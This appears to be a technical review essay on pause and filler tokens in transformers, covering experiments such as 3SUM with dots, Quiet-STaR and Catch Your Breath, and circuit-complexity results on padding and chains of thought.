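Unlike a dot, a trained pause token has its own learned vector, which adds parameters, and it changes the data that the model trains on. Neither difference has to do with how much computation the extra position allows.

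The pause token adds 1,024 parameters according to Goyal and colleagues, although their table of model sizes implies 2,048, to a model with more than a billion. Such a small vector can't store many answers, but it could still act as a cue. Researchers often steer a frozen model with a "soft prompt", a short row of learned vectors, and *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens* (2025) treats pauses as a variant of its own trained tokens, whose number it compares to the length of a soft prompt. The idea that the pause acts as a cue is less convincing here, because Goyal and colleagues finetuned all of the model's weights, so the model without pauses could learn to treat every prompt as a SQuAD question without a special token. Also, going from 10 pauses to 50 adds no parameters, yet it raised the SQuAD score from 51.7 to 55.9. On GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, though, 10 pauses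 did better than 50.

The training data also seem unlikely to explain the gain on SQuAD. Both models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so the pause model was trained on about 10% less real text. When it was finetuned and tested without pauses, it scored 38.4 on SQuAD, only two points above the standard model. Goyal and colleagues found clear gains in this condition on just two tasks, CoQA and PhysicalIQA, and on those tasks pauses at test time gave almost no further gain.

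This control removes pauses from both finetuning and the test, so it doesn't isolate their effect at test time. Removing them only at test time made accuracy fall drastically. But that fall could reflect an unfamiliar format, because the model had never had to answer these questions without a delay.

Goyal and colleagues also compare pauses with other uses of the same computation. Ten pauses after a 100-token prompt take about as much computation as adding two layers, which would increase the model's parameter count by roughly 10%. They argue that such a small increase in size would never improve SQuAD results as much as the pauses did. This is plausible, but they did not train the larger model to check.

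They also moved the pauses in front of the question, and the SQuAD score still rose to 44.0. In this finetuning setup, attention within the prompt runs in both directions, so pauses at the front could attend to everything after them in the prompt. The gain therefore need not be a cue effect, and it doesn't conflict with Brauer and colleagues' null result for filler placed before the question.

### Pauses compared with generated thoughts

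Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, filled the delay with words. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to write a short hidden thought after every token of ordinary web text:

1. The model generates several candidate thoughts after each token, between learned markers for the start and end of a thought.
2. It predicts the coming text with and without the thought, and a small added network decides how to mix the two predictions.
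3. Training makes a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the real continuation by more than the average candidate did.

After this training, and without fine-tuning on either benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonSenseQA. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Zelikman and colleagues regard Goyal's pause token as acting as the whole thought, and report that reasoning in language helps significantly more.

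The closest case in Goyal's experiments is a standard model that was first given pauses in finetuning. With 10 pauses, it gained about two points on CommonSenseQA and lost slightly on GSM8K. Using pauses in both pretraining and finetuning gave about eight points on CommonSenseQA, not far short of the 11 that Mistral gained from thoughts. Mistral is much larger and was trained quite differently, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that thoughts had their clearest advantage in maths, where the steps are mostly sequential.

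The comparison suggests that words can do something that pauses can't, but it doesn't show whether the difference is due to content, feedback or Quiet-STaR's reward for useful thoughts.

### Letting the model decide when to answer

Goyal's method makes the model wait for the last pause even if it can already predict the next word. The model also isn't given the number of pauses in advance, so it may prepare a prediction at every step instead of spreading its computation across all of them. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lets the model request another step by outputting "don't know".

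Let tᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token at step i, and dᵢ the probability that it says "don't know" there. It answers at step i if it has passed at every earlier step and doesn't pass now:

P(i) = d₁ · d₂ · … · dᵢ₋₁ · (1 − dᵢ), with d = 0 at the last step.

The loss is −log Σ P(i) tᵢ, where P(i) is the probability that the model answers at step i and tᵢ is the probability it gives the correct token there. The loss is lower when the model tends to answer at the steps where it is most accurate. For example, if there is a single pause, with t₁ = 0.2 and t₂ = 0.6, a model that outputs "don't know" at the first step half the time has an expected accuracy of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. If it does so 90% of the time, its expected accuracy is 0.56. Training therefore raises the probability of "don't know" wherever waiting helps. Standard pause training uses only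 −log t at the last step.

In the experiments, the researchers inserted all the pauses after every token, in training and at test time. The model chose which position its answer came from, but this choice saved no computation because all the pauses were inserted anyway. The researchers describe a version that inserts pauses only on request, but they did not use it.

They finetuned two of Google's Gemma models on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

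| Training | Gemma 1 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 12.173 | 10.670 |
| No pauses, four times as much text | 11.953 | 10.694 |
| Three pauses, answer at the last | 11.983 | 10.359 |
| Three pauses, model chooses | 11.657 | 10.131 |

The last two rows differ only in the loss and in where the answer comes from, so neither added computation nor added text can explain the gap between them. Control over the answer improved perplexity by 2% to 3%. Forcing the model to stop early at random removed this advantage.

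The second row shows results with more real text in the pause positions, at the same training compute, to test whether pauses are a good use of computation. For the smaller model, the extra text helped slightly more than standard pauses, and only self-paced pauses helped more than the extra text. For the larger model, pauses did much better than the extra text, but the extra text made perplexity slightly worse, which is odd enough that this baseline may not be fair.

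Even standard pauses helped these models, although they had not been pretrained with pauses. Galashov and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from Goyal's. They gave the first, second and third pause separate vectors, gave consecutive pauses the same position number, and put pauses after every token instead of scattering a few. The amount of training with pauses may also matter. Their finetuning covered 6.4 million sequences of 2,048 tokens with three pauses per token, or about 39 billion pauses, nearly twice as many as in Goyal's pretraining.

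The model requested few extra steps after fragments such as "didn" and "isn", where the next token is almost certain, and many after plural nouns such as "players" and "projects", which many different tokens could follow. Its requests correlated only moderately with how much the extra steps helped (0.38 at the first step and less at later ones).

On GSM8K, the larger Gemma model wrote out a chain of thought in every condition, after some extra training on the task. It scored 47.6% without pauses, 53.2% with standard pauses and 53.9% when it chose its own timing. The pauses came after every token, including those of the written reasoning. So blank positions can add to the gain from a chain of thought, and nearly all of the benefit here came from adding pauses rather than from letting the model choose the timing. However, Galashov and colleagues report no baseline with equal computation for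 this test. They also report gains on HellaSwag, but all their scores there are between 24% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Pauses that change what the model learns

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, propose that pauses help mainly during training. Normally, the model uses the full stop at the end of a reasoning step to predict the first word of the next step. If a pause follows the full stop, the model makes that prediction from the pause instead, and the full stop receives an error signal only indirectly, from later positions. Kim and colleagues think this protects what the model had already learned and lets the full stop summarize the step it ends.

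To test the first idea, they taught a tiny transformer one set of number sequences and then another. Its loss on the first set rose to about 1.5 when the second stage included pauses, and to 6 when it didn't. They measured this loss on sequences without pauses, so extra room at test time can't explain the difference. In a longer version of the experiment, the gap was smaller, with a loss of 2.7 with pauses and 5.8 without. Guessing uniformly among the 37 possible values gives a loss of about 3.6, so the model trained without pauses did worse than guessing.

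A simple alternative explanation is that the model may have learned to use the pauses to tell the two sets apart, since the second set always came with pauses and the first never did. Such a cue effect might not protect old knowledge if the two tasks looked alike.

For the second idea, the researchers finetuned a small Qwen model on artificial maths problems and trained a simple classifier to read each step's result from the vector at the full stop. The classifier succeeded 28% of the time when the model had been finetuned with pauses, 13% when it had been finetuned without them, and 18% before any finetuning.

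They then used a larger Qwen model to compare different places for the pauses, keeping the number of pauses the same. The scores are averages over five maths tests and four coding tests.

| Finetuning | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| After the question | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random places in the solution | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before words the model finds hard to predict | 46.4 | 66.9 |
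| At the ends of steps | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| At the ends of steps, with the model trained to predict them | 51.3 | 64.9 |

Placement matters more than we would expect if pauses helped only by adding room for computation. *SPOT* (2026), another method for training with pauses, includes a second training stage because models can remain sensitive to the position and number of pauses. Pauses can also serve as punctuation. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) puts one after each paragraph of a long text to help the model spread its attention across the whole text.

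Putting pauses at the ends of steps probably has a real but modest advantage. Most of the 2.5-point gain in maths comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the model solved 15 instead of 11. Without that set, the gain is 0.6 points. But Kim and colleagues ran the same comparison on six models, and pauses at the ends of steps scored higher on all six even without AMC23, by 0.6 to 3.5 points.

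They also tried pauses in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. The model wrote its solutions without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when computing the update to its weights. Average scores rose by 1.3 points for one model and 0.4 for another. The second gain depends entirely on AMC23, so the results are weak evidence that pauses can help a model that never uses them when answering.

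None of this explains the jump on SQuAD well. Goyal's pauses came between the question and the answer, the placement that hurt maths and helped code in Kim's comparison, and the model did well only when it had them at test time. A better test would be to finetune one model on a mixture of examples with and without pauses, then compare its answers in each format. Because the model would have trained on both formats, any advantage for the pause format would have to come from the delay or from a cue, and varying the number of pauses would help distinguish the two.

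## Dots that solve 3SUM: the experiments of Pfau, Merrill and Bowman

Goyal's pause tokens helped most on reading comprehension, but it is hard to tell what they did there, because nobody can list the calculations a model needs to answer questions about a passage. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers on 3SUM, a puzzle whose calculations we can count. With a row of dots before the answer, their model scored 100% on puzzles where a model without dots did little better than chance. But the dots helped only when the training data also contained written solutions of a particular kind.

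### Three tuples that sum to zero

A 3SUM puzzle is a list of short tuples of digits. The question is whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in every place. "Modulo 10" means that we keep only the last digit of each sum, so 7 + 5 gives 2 and nothing carries over to the next place. Formally, for tuples x₁, …, xₙ with d digits each, the answer is True if there are three different positions i, j and k such that

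xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10) in all d places.

One of the researchers' examples has four two-digit tuples: A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. We can solve it by adding each pair of tuples and looking for a third that cancels the sum.

| Pair | Sum | Tuple that would cancel it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | No |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
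| B + D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

C + D is 35 because 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 3 = 5. Adding B gives 3 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 5 = 10, which are both zero modulo 10, so the answer is True. The only match is B, C and D, but it shows up three times because any two of these tuples determine the third.

The written chain of thought in the training data uses the same method. For this puzzle it reads "AB 70 AC 27 AD 18 BC 97 BD 88 CD B", followed by the answer. Each pair comes with its sum, unless another tuple cancels the sum, in which case the chain names that tuple. (By this rule the chain should also name D after BC and C after BD, but the printed example marks only the last pair.)

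The steps in this chain hardly depend on each other, unlike most reasoning that people write down, where later steps use earlier results. We don't need A + B to work out C + D, so six people could each take one pair and finish at the same time.

### How a model can do this with dots

Suppose we replace the six written sums with six dots. The dots all look alike, but the model can tell them apart by their positions. Pfau and colleagues describe a procedure that it could then follow:

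1. In one layer, the model computes one sum at each dot. At the sixth dot, for example, an attention head can split its weight between C and D and so bring in both tuples, and the MLP can turn them into 35.
2. In the next layer, the model compares the sum at each dot with all the tuples in the list. At the sixth dot, it finds that B cancels 35. It has to ignore C and D themselves, since the three tuples must be different.
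3. In a later layer, the position that produces the answer attends to all the dots, and the model outputs True if there was a match at any of them.

A longer list needs more dots because it has more pairs (66 for 12 tuples, 91 for 14). It doesn't need more layers, because the procedure does many computations in parallel and very few in sequence.

Without the dots, the model has to do all this at the positions of the tuples and the answer. Twelve tuples form 220 possible triples, but a layer of attention compares positions only in pairs. The researchers therefore expected the model to answer correctly without dots for short lists, where the existing positions have enough spare capacity, and to fail for longer ones.

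### Results with and without dots

The researchers used a scaled-down version of Meta's Llama model with 34 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They started from random weights and trained it on 10 million puzzles. Half of the training examples contained the written chain, and the other half had dots in its place. They then tested the model on 2,000 new puzzles with dots only. For comparison, they trained a separate model to answer immediately, and gave it 25 passes through the data instead of five.

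On lists of six three-digit tuples, both models learned the task. On lists of 12, the model with dots scored 100% and the model without them scored 66%, which the researchers describe as near random. The model with dots also scored 100% when it wrote out a chain of thought instead, so on this task the dots worked as well as a chain of thought.

The gap also appeared on shorter lists if the tuples had more digits, which made the puzzle harder without adding dots. Three digits per tuple were enough for lists of ten tuples, but lists of eight needed at least six. The researchers tried this because their main experiment used more than 100 dots, and they wondered whether a model with many more layers would need an impractical number of dots before it gained anything.

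These results are strong evidence that the extra positions themselves can help, since the dots supply neither content nor feedback. A cue effect is also unlikely, because this model was trained only on 3SUM and so had no earlier behavior for the dots to change, and the comparison model was trained from the start to answer immediately.

Another problem with the comparison is that only the model with dots had seen written sums during training. The sums may have taught it something that would have improved immediate answers too. The researchers partly checked this in the experiment with longer tuples, where they trained the model without dots on a mixture of immediate answers and written chains. It did better than a model trained on immediate answers alone, but worse than the model with dots. However, those chains followed a different method from the pairwise sums, so the check doesn't completely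 rule out this explanation.

The results also don't prove that a four-layer transformer cannot solve these puzzles without dots. The researchers mention a heuristic bound from earlier theoretical work, which implies that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 tuples. They consider the bound unrealistically loose because it ignores the difficulty of learning, and their own model failed at 12 tuples without dots. But training may have failed to find a solution that exists. That possibility matters less for the practical question of whether extra positions help a model that has to learn from data.

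### Checking that the model computes at the dots

We can't tell from a perfect score what happens at the dots, so Pfau and colleagues measured how much the answer depended on them. Their model was trained on lists of 14 three-digit tuples with 184 dots, about two for each of the 91 pairs of tuples. They froze every layer before the final attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. The frozen layers couldn't learn a new method, so the retrained layer had to rely on what those layers already computed.

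The researchers repeated this with different numbers of dots. Accuracy rose steadily as the number increased, and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. They had expected accuracy to level off early, because the model needs to add up each pair only once, which takes about half of the 184 positions.

The researchers ran a control to check whether the retrained layer was solving the puzzles itself, and did better with more dots only because it had more positions to attend to. They used a model trained with dots on lists of ten single digits. These puzzles didn't require dots, since another model had solved them perfectly without any. The retrained layer reached 100% with only 2% of the dots, the smallest number they tried, so retraining the last layer doesn't by itself create a need for dots.

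The probe is good evidence that the dots hold information the model needs for the harder puzzles. It doesn't show that each dot handles a particular pair, because the model could have divided the work another way and produced a similar curve.

### Repeating the question in 2SUM-Transform

The second task starts from an easier problem, 2SUM, in which the model counts the pairs of tuples that sum to zero. A standard transformer can do this in one pass. To make it harder, the researchers shifted every digit by an offset and revealed the offsets only at the end of the list.

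Suppose that the original tuples are 37 and 73, which cancel. If the offsets are 4 and 1 for the first tuple and 2 and 5 for the second, the model receives 78 and 98. Only the last token of the input identifies which of ten possible sets of offsets was used. The model can't use that information at the tuples' positions, because they can't attend to later tokens. It could check the tuples against all ten sets there, but that would take ten times as many comparisons.

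The filler for this task was a second copy of the list with dots mixed in. Because the copy came after the offsets, the model could recover each original tuple at its repeated position and then count the pairs. In the chain-of-thought condition, the model wrote out the original tuples.

| 2SUM-Transform | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Repeated list with dots | 93.6% |
| No intermediate tokens | 78.7% |
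| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Chain of thought raises the score from 78.7% to 95.1%, a gain of 16.4 points. Filler raises it to 93.6%, a gain of 14.9 points, or about 91% of the gain from chain of thought. The models typically reached 75% during their first pass through the data. The model without intermediate tokens improved only slightly after that, and learned little beyond how often each answer occurs.

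These scores are the best of five training runs for each condition, and the runs varied considerably. The scores show what a model can learn with such filler, but not how reliably it learns it.

Unlike the dots in the 3SUM experiment, this filler also repeats information that the model needs, at positions where the model can finally use it. The gain still can't come from written intermediate results, because the filler copies the tuples in their shifted form. But part of it may come from having the digits there again, without fetching them through attention. The researchers chose this format to resemble a model repeating a question before answering it. They point out that the same difficulty arises whenever a question follows a long document, since a language model has to process the document before it knows what to look for.

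### Why the model needed parallel demonstrations

In the experiments so far, half of the training examples for 3SUM included written sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, using lists of 14 three-digit tuples, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. The model had the same architecture and the same dots, and we know that weights exist that solve the puzzle, but training didn't find them.

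The written sums provide a much more detailed training signal. If the model writes 34 instead of 35 after "CD", the error at that position can be used to correct that particular sum. With dots, the only informative error comes from the final True or False. The model would have to learn from this signal alone to assign pairs to positions, add their digits modulo 10 and search for a third tuple. Getting only one of these steps right probably does little to improve the final answer.

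It also makes sense that the ability carries over from the written sums to the dots. To write "35", the model has to add C and D within one pass, using the digits in the question. Training on written sums therefore teaches it a calculation that it can also do at the same position when dots replace the chain, as long as it can tell from the position which pair to add.

The researchers tested this explanation with another kind of chain, which they call instance-adaptive. In it, the result of one step decides what the next step will be. Take A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The model first looks for three tuples whose first digits sum to zero, and checks the second digits only for those:

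| Triple | First digits | Second digits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, gives 0 | 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, gives 2 |
| A, B, D | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 | Not checked |
| A, C, D | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | Not checked |
| B, C, D | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, gives 0 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, gives 0 |

The written chain lists only A, B, C and B, C, D, because the other two triples fail the first test. This is closer to how a person would solve the puzzle and avoids unnecessary work, but the content of each part of the chain depends on what came before. On a different puzzle, the tenth token might belong to another triple or another stage of the calculation. A model can't run the tenth step at the tenth dot without the earlier results, because they determine what that step is.

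The researchers doubled the number of passes through the data to ten and trained models on a mixture of these chains and dots. As expected, the models did not benefit from the dots in eight of nine runs. The exception, a run on lists of ten tuples, scored above 95%. But that model still scored 93.0% with a tenth of its original dots, so it had probably found a way to solve most of the puzzles without them.

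Ordinary text contains mostly instance-adaptive reasoning. If dots help only after training on parallel solutions, a language model trained on human explanations might never learn to use them, because it would have to derive a parallel method from sequential examples.

This result may not extend to every task, though. Goyal's model learned to use pauses on SQuAD without training on written steps in their place, perhaps because it had already trained with pauses on ordinary text, where even a partial improvement in prediction reduces the loss. 3SUM may be unusually hard to learn from the final answer alone, because adding digits modulo 10 almost correctly is of little use.

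Later attempts to teach a much larger model to use filler also had little success. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences about which filler to produce, but neither that nor supervised fine-tuning gave it a lasting benefit from filler at test time. Those experiments used different tasks and started from a model that already had many habits, so they are not a direct replication, but they support the view that giving a model extra tokens is easier than teaching it to compute with them.

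### Reading the sums underneath the dots

If a model adds up pairs at the dots, it should be possible to find the sums in its internal vectors. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for them in a 3SUM model with the same four-layer architecture. The method was the logit lens, which takes the conversion that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer,

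zˡ = hˡ W,

where hˡ is the vector after layer *l* and W is the model's output matrix. The highest scores in zˡ indicate which tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

In the first two layers, the top tokens were mostly digits from the puzzle and the intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear among them in the third layer. By the fourth, the top token was almost always a dot, and the second-ranked token was often a digit from the hidden chain. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the calculation in its early layers and then overwrites the result with a dot, because it was trained to output a dot.

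Bharadwaj then changed the software so that whenever a dot ranked first, it picked the highest-ranked token that wasn't a dot. This produced text resembling the original chain without reducing the accuracy of the final answers. Replacing the dots with random tokens did worse.

The second test is weaker than it looks. The software fed each recovered token back into the model. Once the model received a few digits instead of dots, it could have gone on to solve the puzzle in writing, as it had learned to do from the written chains in half of its training examples. The comparison also checked only the True or False answers, not the recovered steps.

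The rankings by layer are more informative, because they describe the model while it is still producing dots. If the second-ranked token is the correct next step of the chain, the model must have computed something close to that step, but we don't know whether it used the result for its answer. A model that has learned to write both chains and dots might rank the next token of the chain second even if it solves the puzzle in a separate computation.

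This possibility is hard to dismiss because the puzzles were small. They had seven tuples of three digits, and Pfau and colleagues found that their model could solve lists of six such tuples without dots. Bharadwaj also describes the training data as a mixture of dots and instance-adaptive chains, and models trained on that mixture had failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. A more convincing experiment would use lists of 12 tuples and parallel chains, leave the dots in place, and change the hidden sum at one dot to see whether the answer changes.

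Decoding may also be easier here than in a model that learned to use filler by itself. In these experiments each dot replaced exactly one written token, so training did not push the model to arrange its intermediate results in a new way.

### A small model and a parallel task

The 3SUM experiments show that a transformer can learn to replace a chain of thought with dots, which the earlier failures had left in doubt. They don't show whether large language models do so on ordinary problems, because the model tested was thousands of times smaller than the largest ones and was trained on millions of examples of a single puzzle.

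The model also received each tuple, such as 75, as a ready-made vector that marked its digits and its place in the list. A language model would instead read the tuple as one or more tokens and learn what they mean. The researchers used vectors to save computation. They estimate that with ordinary digit tokens, they would have needed lists √(2d) times as long to see the same gap, where d is the number of digits per tuple. For three-digit tuples, that is about 2.4 times as long. The comparison is still fair, since the models with and without dots both received vectors, but the exact length at which dots begin to help means little for other models.

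The choice of task is a more important limitation. The researchers picked 3SUM because it splits into many independent pieces, and theory suggests that filler could replace a long chain only on such tasks. Adding a reasonable number of dots doesn't let a transformer solve problems outside TC0, the class of highly parallel problems, although it may help with problems inside that class.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied a task at the other extreme. The model has to find the combined effect of a series of rotations, drawn from a set of 60, whose order matters. No known method does this for long series in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Four-layer transformers that wrote down the result after every rotation were always right, even for series of 128. When filler replaced what they had written, their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing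 among 60 answers.

That drop doesn't prove much by itself, since the models had never trained with filler. But He and colleagues also trained models to answer without a chain, giving them the correct running result as a target at every position. This is at least as much guidance as the written sums provided in 3SUM. Still, models with two layers could follow only about the first 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. The limit grew with the number of layers, as we would expect if the models were short of serial depth, which dots wouldn't supply.

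According to Pfau and colleagues, whether large models will learn to use filler depends on two conditions. Problems that split into parallel parts must be common in natural language, and ordinary text must train models to solve them in parallel, rather than only show solutions in which each step depends on the last. If both conditions hold, they expect large models to learn to use filler. They doubt that adding integers is complex enough to reveal this ability in a large model, and think natural-language tasks might work better.

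Their experiments give more reason to doubt the second condition than the first. Questions that require several independent facts are much easier to think of than texts that demonstrate parallel computation as clearly as a list of pairwise sums. Yet both Greenblatt and Brauer et al. later found large models that benefit from filler tokens without being specially trained to use them, so either ordinary training includes more suitable examples than the 3SUM results suggest, or large models need fewer of them.

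## What theorems say about padding and chains of thought

Since the 3SUM experiments, theorists have shown that an idealised transformer with enough blank tokens can solve every problem in TC0, the class of highly parallel problems, and no others. With a long enough chain of thought, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both results describe a model with a fixed number of layers whose inputs grow without limit, so applying them to a 60-layer model and a 100-word question requires care.

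### Circuits and the classes TC0, NC1 and P

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of bits into a one-bit answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time. Circuit depth therefore corresponds to serial depth in a transformer, and the number of gates at a level corresponds to parallel width.

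A circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. The circuit classes below require polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵.

| Class | What it allows | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two binary numbers |
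| TC0 | The same, plus gates that take a majority vote | Fixed | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC1 | AND and OR gates with two inputs each, and NOT gates | Grows like log n | Combining a list of n shuffles |
| P | Any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Can grow like a power of n | Finding the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Most theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it, or even ruled out that TC0 contains all of P. Many of the limits below therefore carry the condition "unless TC0 = NC1".

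### Why blanks do not lift the bound

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately. The result assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits. Each layer multiplies and divides such numbers and sums them across n positions, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can do all of this. Stacking 60 layers multiplies the depth by 60, so it stays fixed. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

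Adding polynomially many blanks doesn't change this:

1. For any sequence of m tokens, a circuit with a fixed depth D and at most mᶜ gates can imitate the transformer, where c is a constant.
2. With n input tokens and nᵏ blanks, m = n + nᵏ, which is at most 2nᵏ.
3. The circuit then has at most (2nᵏ)ᶜ = 2ᶜ · nᵏᶜ gates, which is still polynomial in n, and its depth is still D.

The blanks are the same for every question, so they can be built into the circuit. The argument doesn't apply if the number of blanks grows exponentially with the input length n, but with 100 input tokens, 2ⁿ blanks is about 10³⁰.

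### Shuffling five cards

Suppose that five cards lie in the order ABCDE and a question lists some shuffles. The task is to find the final order.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the first card to the end | A C D E B |
| Reverse the order | B E D C A |

A chain of thought can write out the right-hand column line by line, because each line depends only on the previous line and the next shuffle. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so a model could represent each order with a single token and solve a list of n shuffles in n steps.

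Without a chain, the problem is much harder for a model of fixed depth. In 1986, David Barrington proved that AC0 circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of five-card shuffles. If TC0 circuits could combine these shuffles, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length, even with polynomially many blanks. With four cards instead of five, the problem is in TC0.

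In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. Some learned to answer immediately, and others learned to write the running order first. A third group answered immediately but was also trained to predict the running order at the positions of the question. This group controlled for the extra information in the chains, because it was trained on the same intermediate results but could not feed them back in. Only the models that wrote a chain solved the task well. The others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one number out of five.

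### What longer chains add

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper shows that the gain from a chain depends on how its length grows with the input.

| Length of the chain | With 1,000 input tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| About log n steps | 10 | Little or nothing new |
| About n steps | 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the shuffles |
| About n² steps | 1,000,000 | Also whether one point in a directed network can reach another |
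| Any polynomial number | A billion, for n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

For chains of about log n steps, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the model stays within L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory. They knew of no specific problem on which so few steps would help. Li and colleagues then showed that a model with fixed-point arithmetic stays within TC0 at this length. Their proof uses a circuit that tries every possible chain at once. If each step writes a 0 or a 1, a chain of 10 steps has 1,024 possible versions. The circuit runs the transformer on all of them and keeps the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. This method fails for a chain of 1,000 steps because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions to try.

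By the same argument, the extra width from filler tokens can replace a short chain of thought, but each additional step replaced requires at least twice the width.

A chain of about n steps works for the shuffles because each written token can hold the state the next step needs. At each step, attention looks up the next input symbol, the last written token supplies the current state, and the MLP works out the new state. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does this in n + 1 steps. But a computer can simulate the whole process in roughly n² time, so a model with a chain of that length can't solve problems that need more time.

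With polynomially many steps, the model can imitate any polynomial-time program. Each token records what the program changed at that step, and the model reads a memory location by attending to the most recent change there. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that running a large transformer for that many steps is probably impractical.

These results also cover more familiar tasks. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that every number fits in a fixed vocabulary. Unless TC0 = NC1, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is some problem size at which a model that answers immediately must fail. With a chain of thought, a fixed-width model with five layers and five attention heads per layer can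 write out the solution to an arithmetic expression of any length, and four layers are enough for the equations.

Feng and colleagues stress that the tasks are difficult because the calculation splits badly into parallel parts, not because there is so much of it. A chain of thought gets around this by feeding the model's output back in as input, which increases what they call the model's "effective depth". In their experiments, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training.

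Li and colleagues show that a chain of T tokens can imitate any circuit with T gates by computing one gate per token. The model writes each gate's result as a token and reads it back in. This feedback resets the depth of the result to zero, however deep the gate was in the original circuit.

They also claim this explains why dots did not help in Wei's experiments. But Wei's model also failed with dots on tasks as small as following two coin flips, and a theorem about inputs that grow without limit can't explain that. The model's lack of training with dots remains a better explanation.

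### How padding reaches all of TC0

TC0 is an upper limit on what a transformer can do with blanks, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman left open whether padded transformers could solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that they can. Their proof expresses each problem as a logical formula, and the transformer uses the blanks to check every combination of values for the formula's variables.

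Take 3SUM with 12 tuples, numbered 0 to 11. The formula is "there are different i, j and k such that x(i) + x(j) + x(k) = 0". It has three variables with 12 possible values each, so there are 12³ = 1,728 ways to fill them in, and the construction uses one blank for each. The model then works through the formula from the inside out:

1. Each blank derives its own values of i, j and k from its position, in the same way that we read off the digits of a number. Blank 1,000 gets i = 4, j = 11 and k = 6, because 1,000 = 6 × 144 + 11 × 12 + 4.
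2. Attention fetches the three tuples with those numbers.
3. The MLP checks whether the tuples are different and sum to zero, and the blank stores the result as true or false.
4. To handle "there is a k", each blank attends equally to the 12 blanks that share its i and j. If at least one of them stores "true", the average is 1/12 or more. If none does, it is zero. The MLP compares the average with 1/24 to tell the two cases apart.
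5. The next layer does the same for j and the one after that for i. Every blank then holds the answer to the whole question.

Each layer evaluates one level of the formula, so the number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested. A longer list of tuples needs more blanks but no more layers.

Other formulas work similarly. For "every k", the model checks whether the average is above 23/24. TC0 also requires a majority test, "for most pairs i and j". To evaluate it, a blank averages over all 144 pairs and compares the result with 1/2. Logicians proved in 1990 that formulas with this majority test describe exactly the problems in TC0, which completes the proof.

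The number of blanks quickly becomes impractical:

| Inputs | Two variables | Three variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 1,728 | 20,736 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

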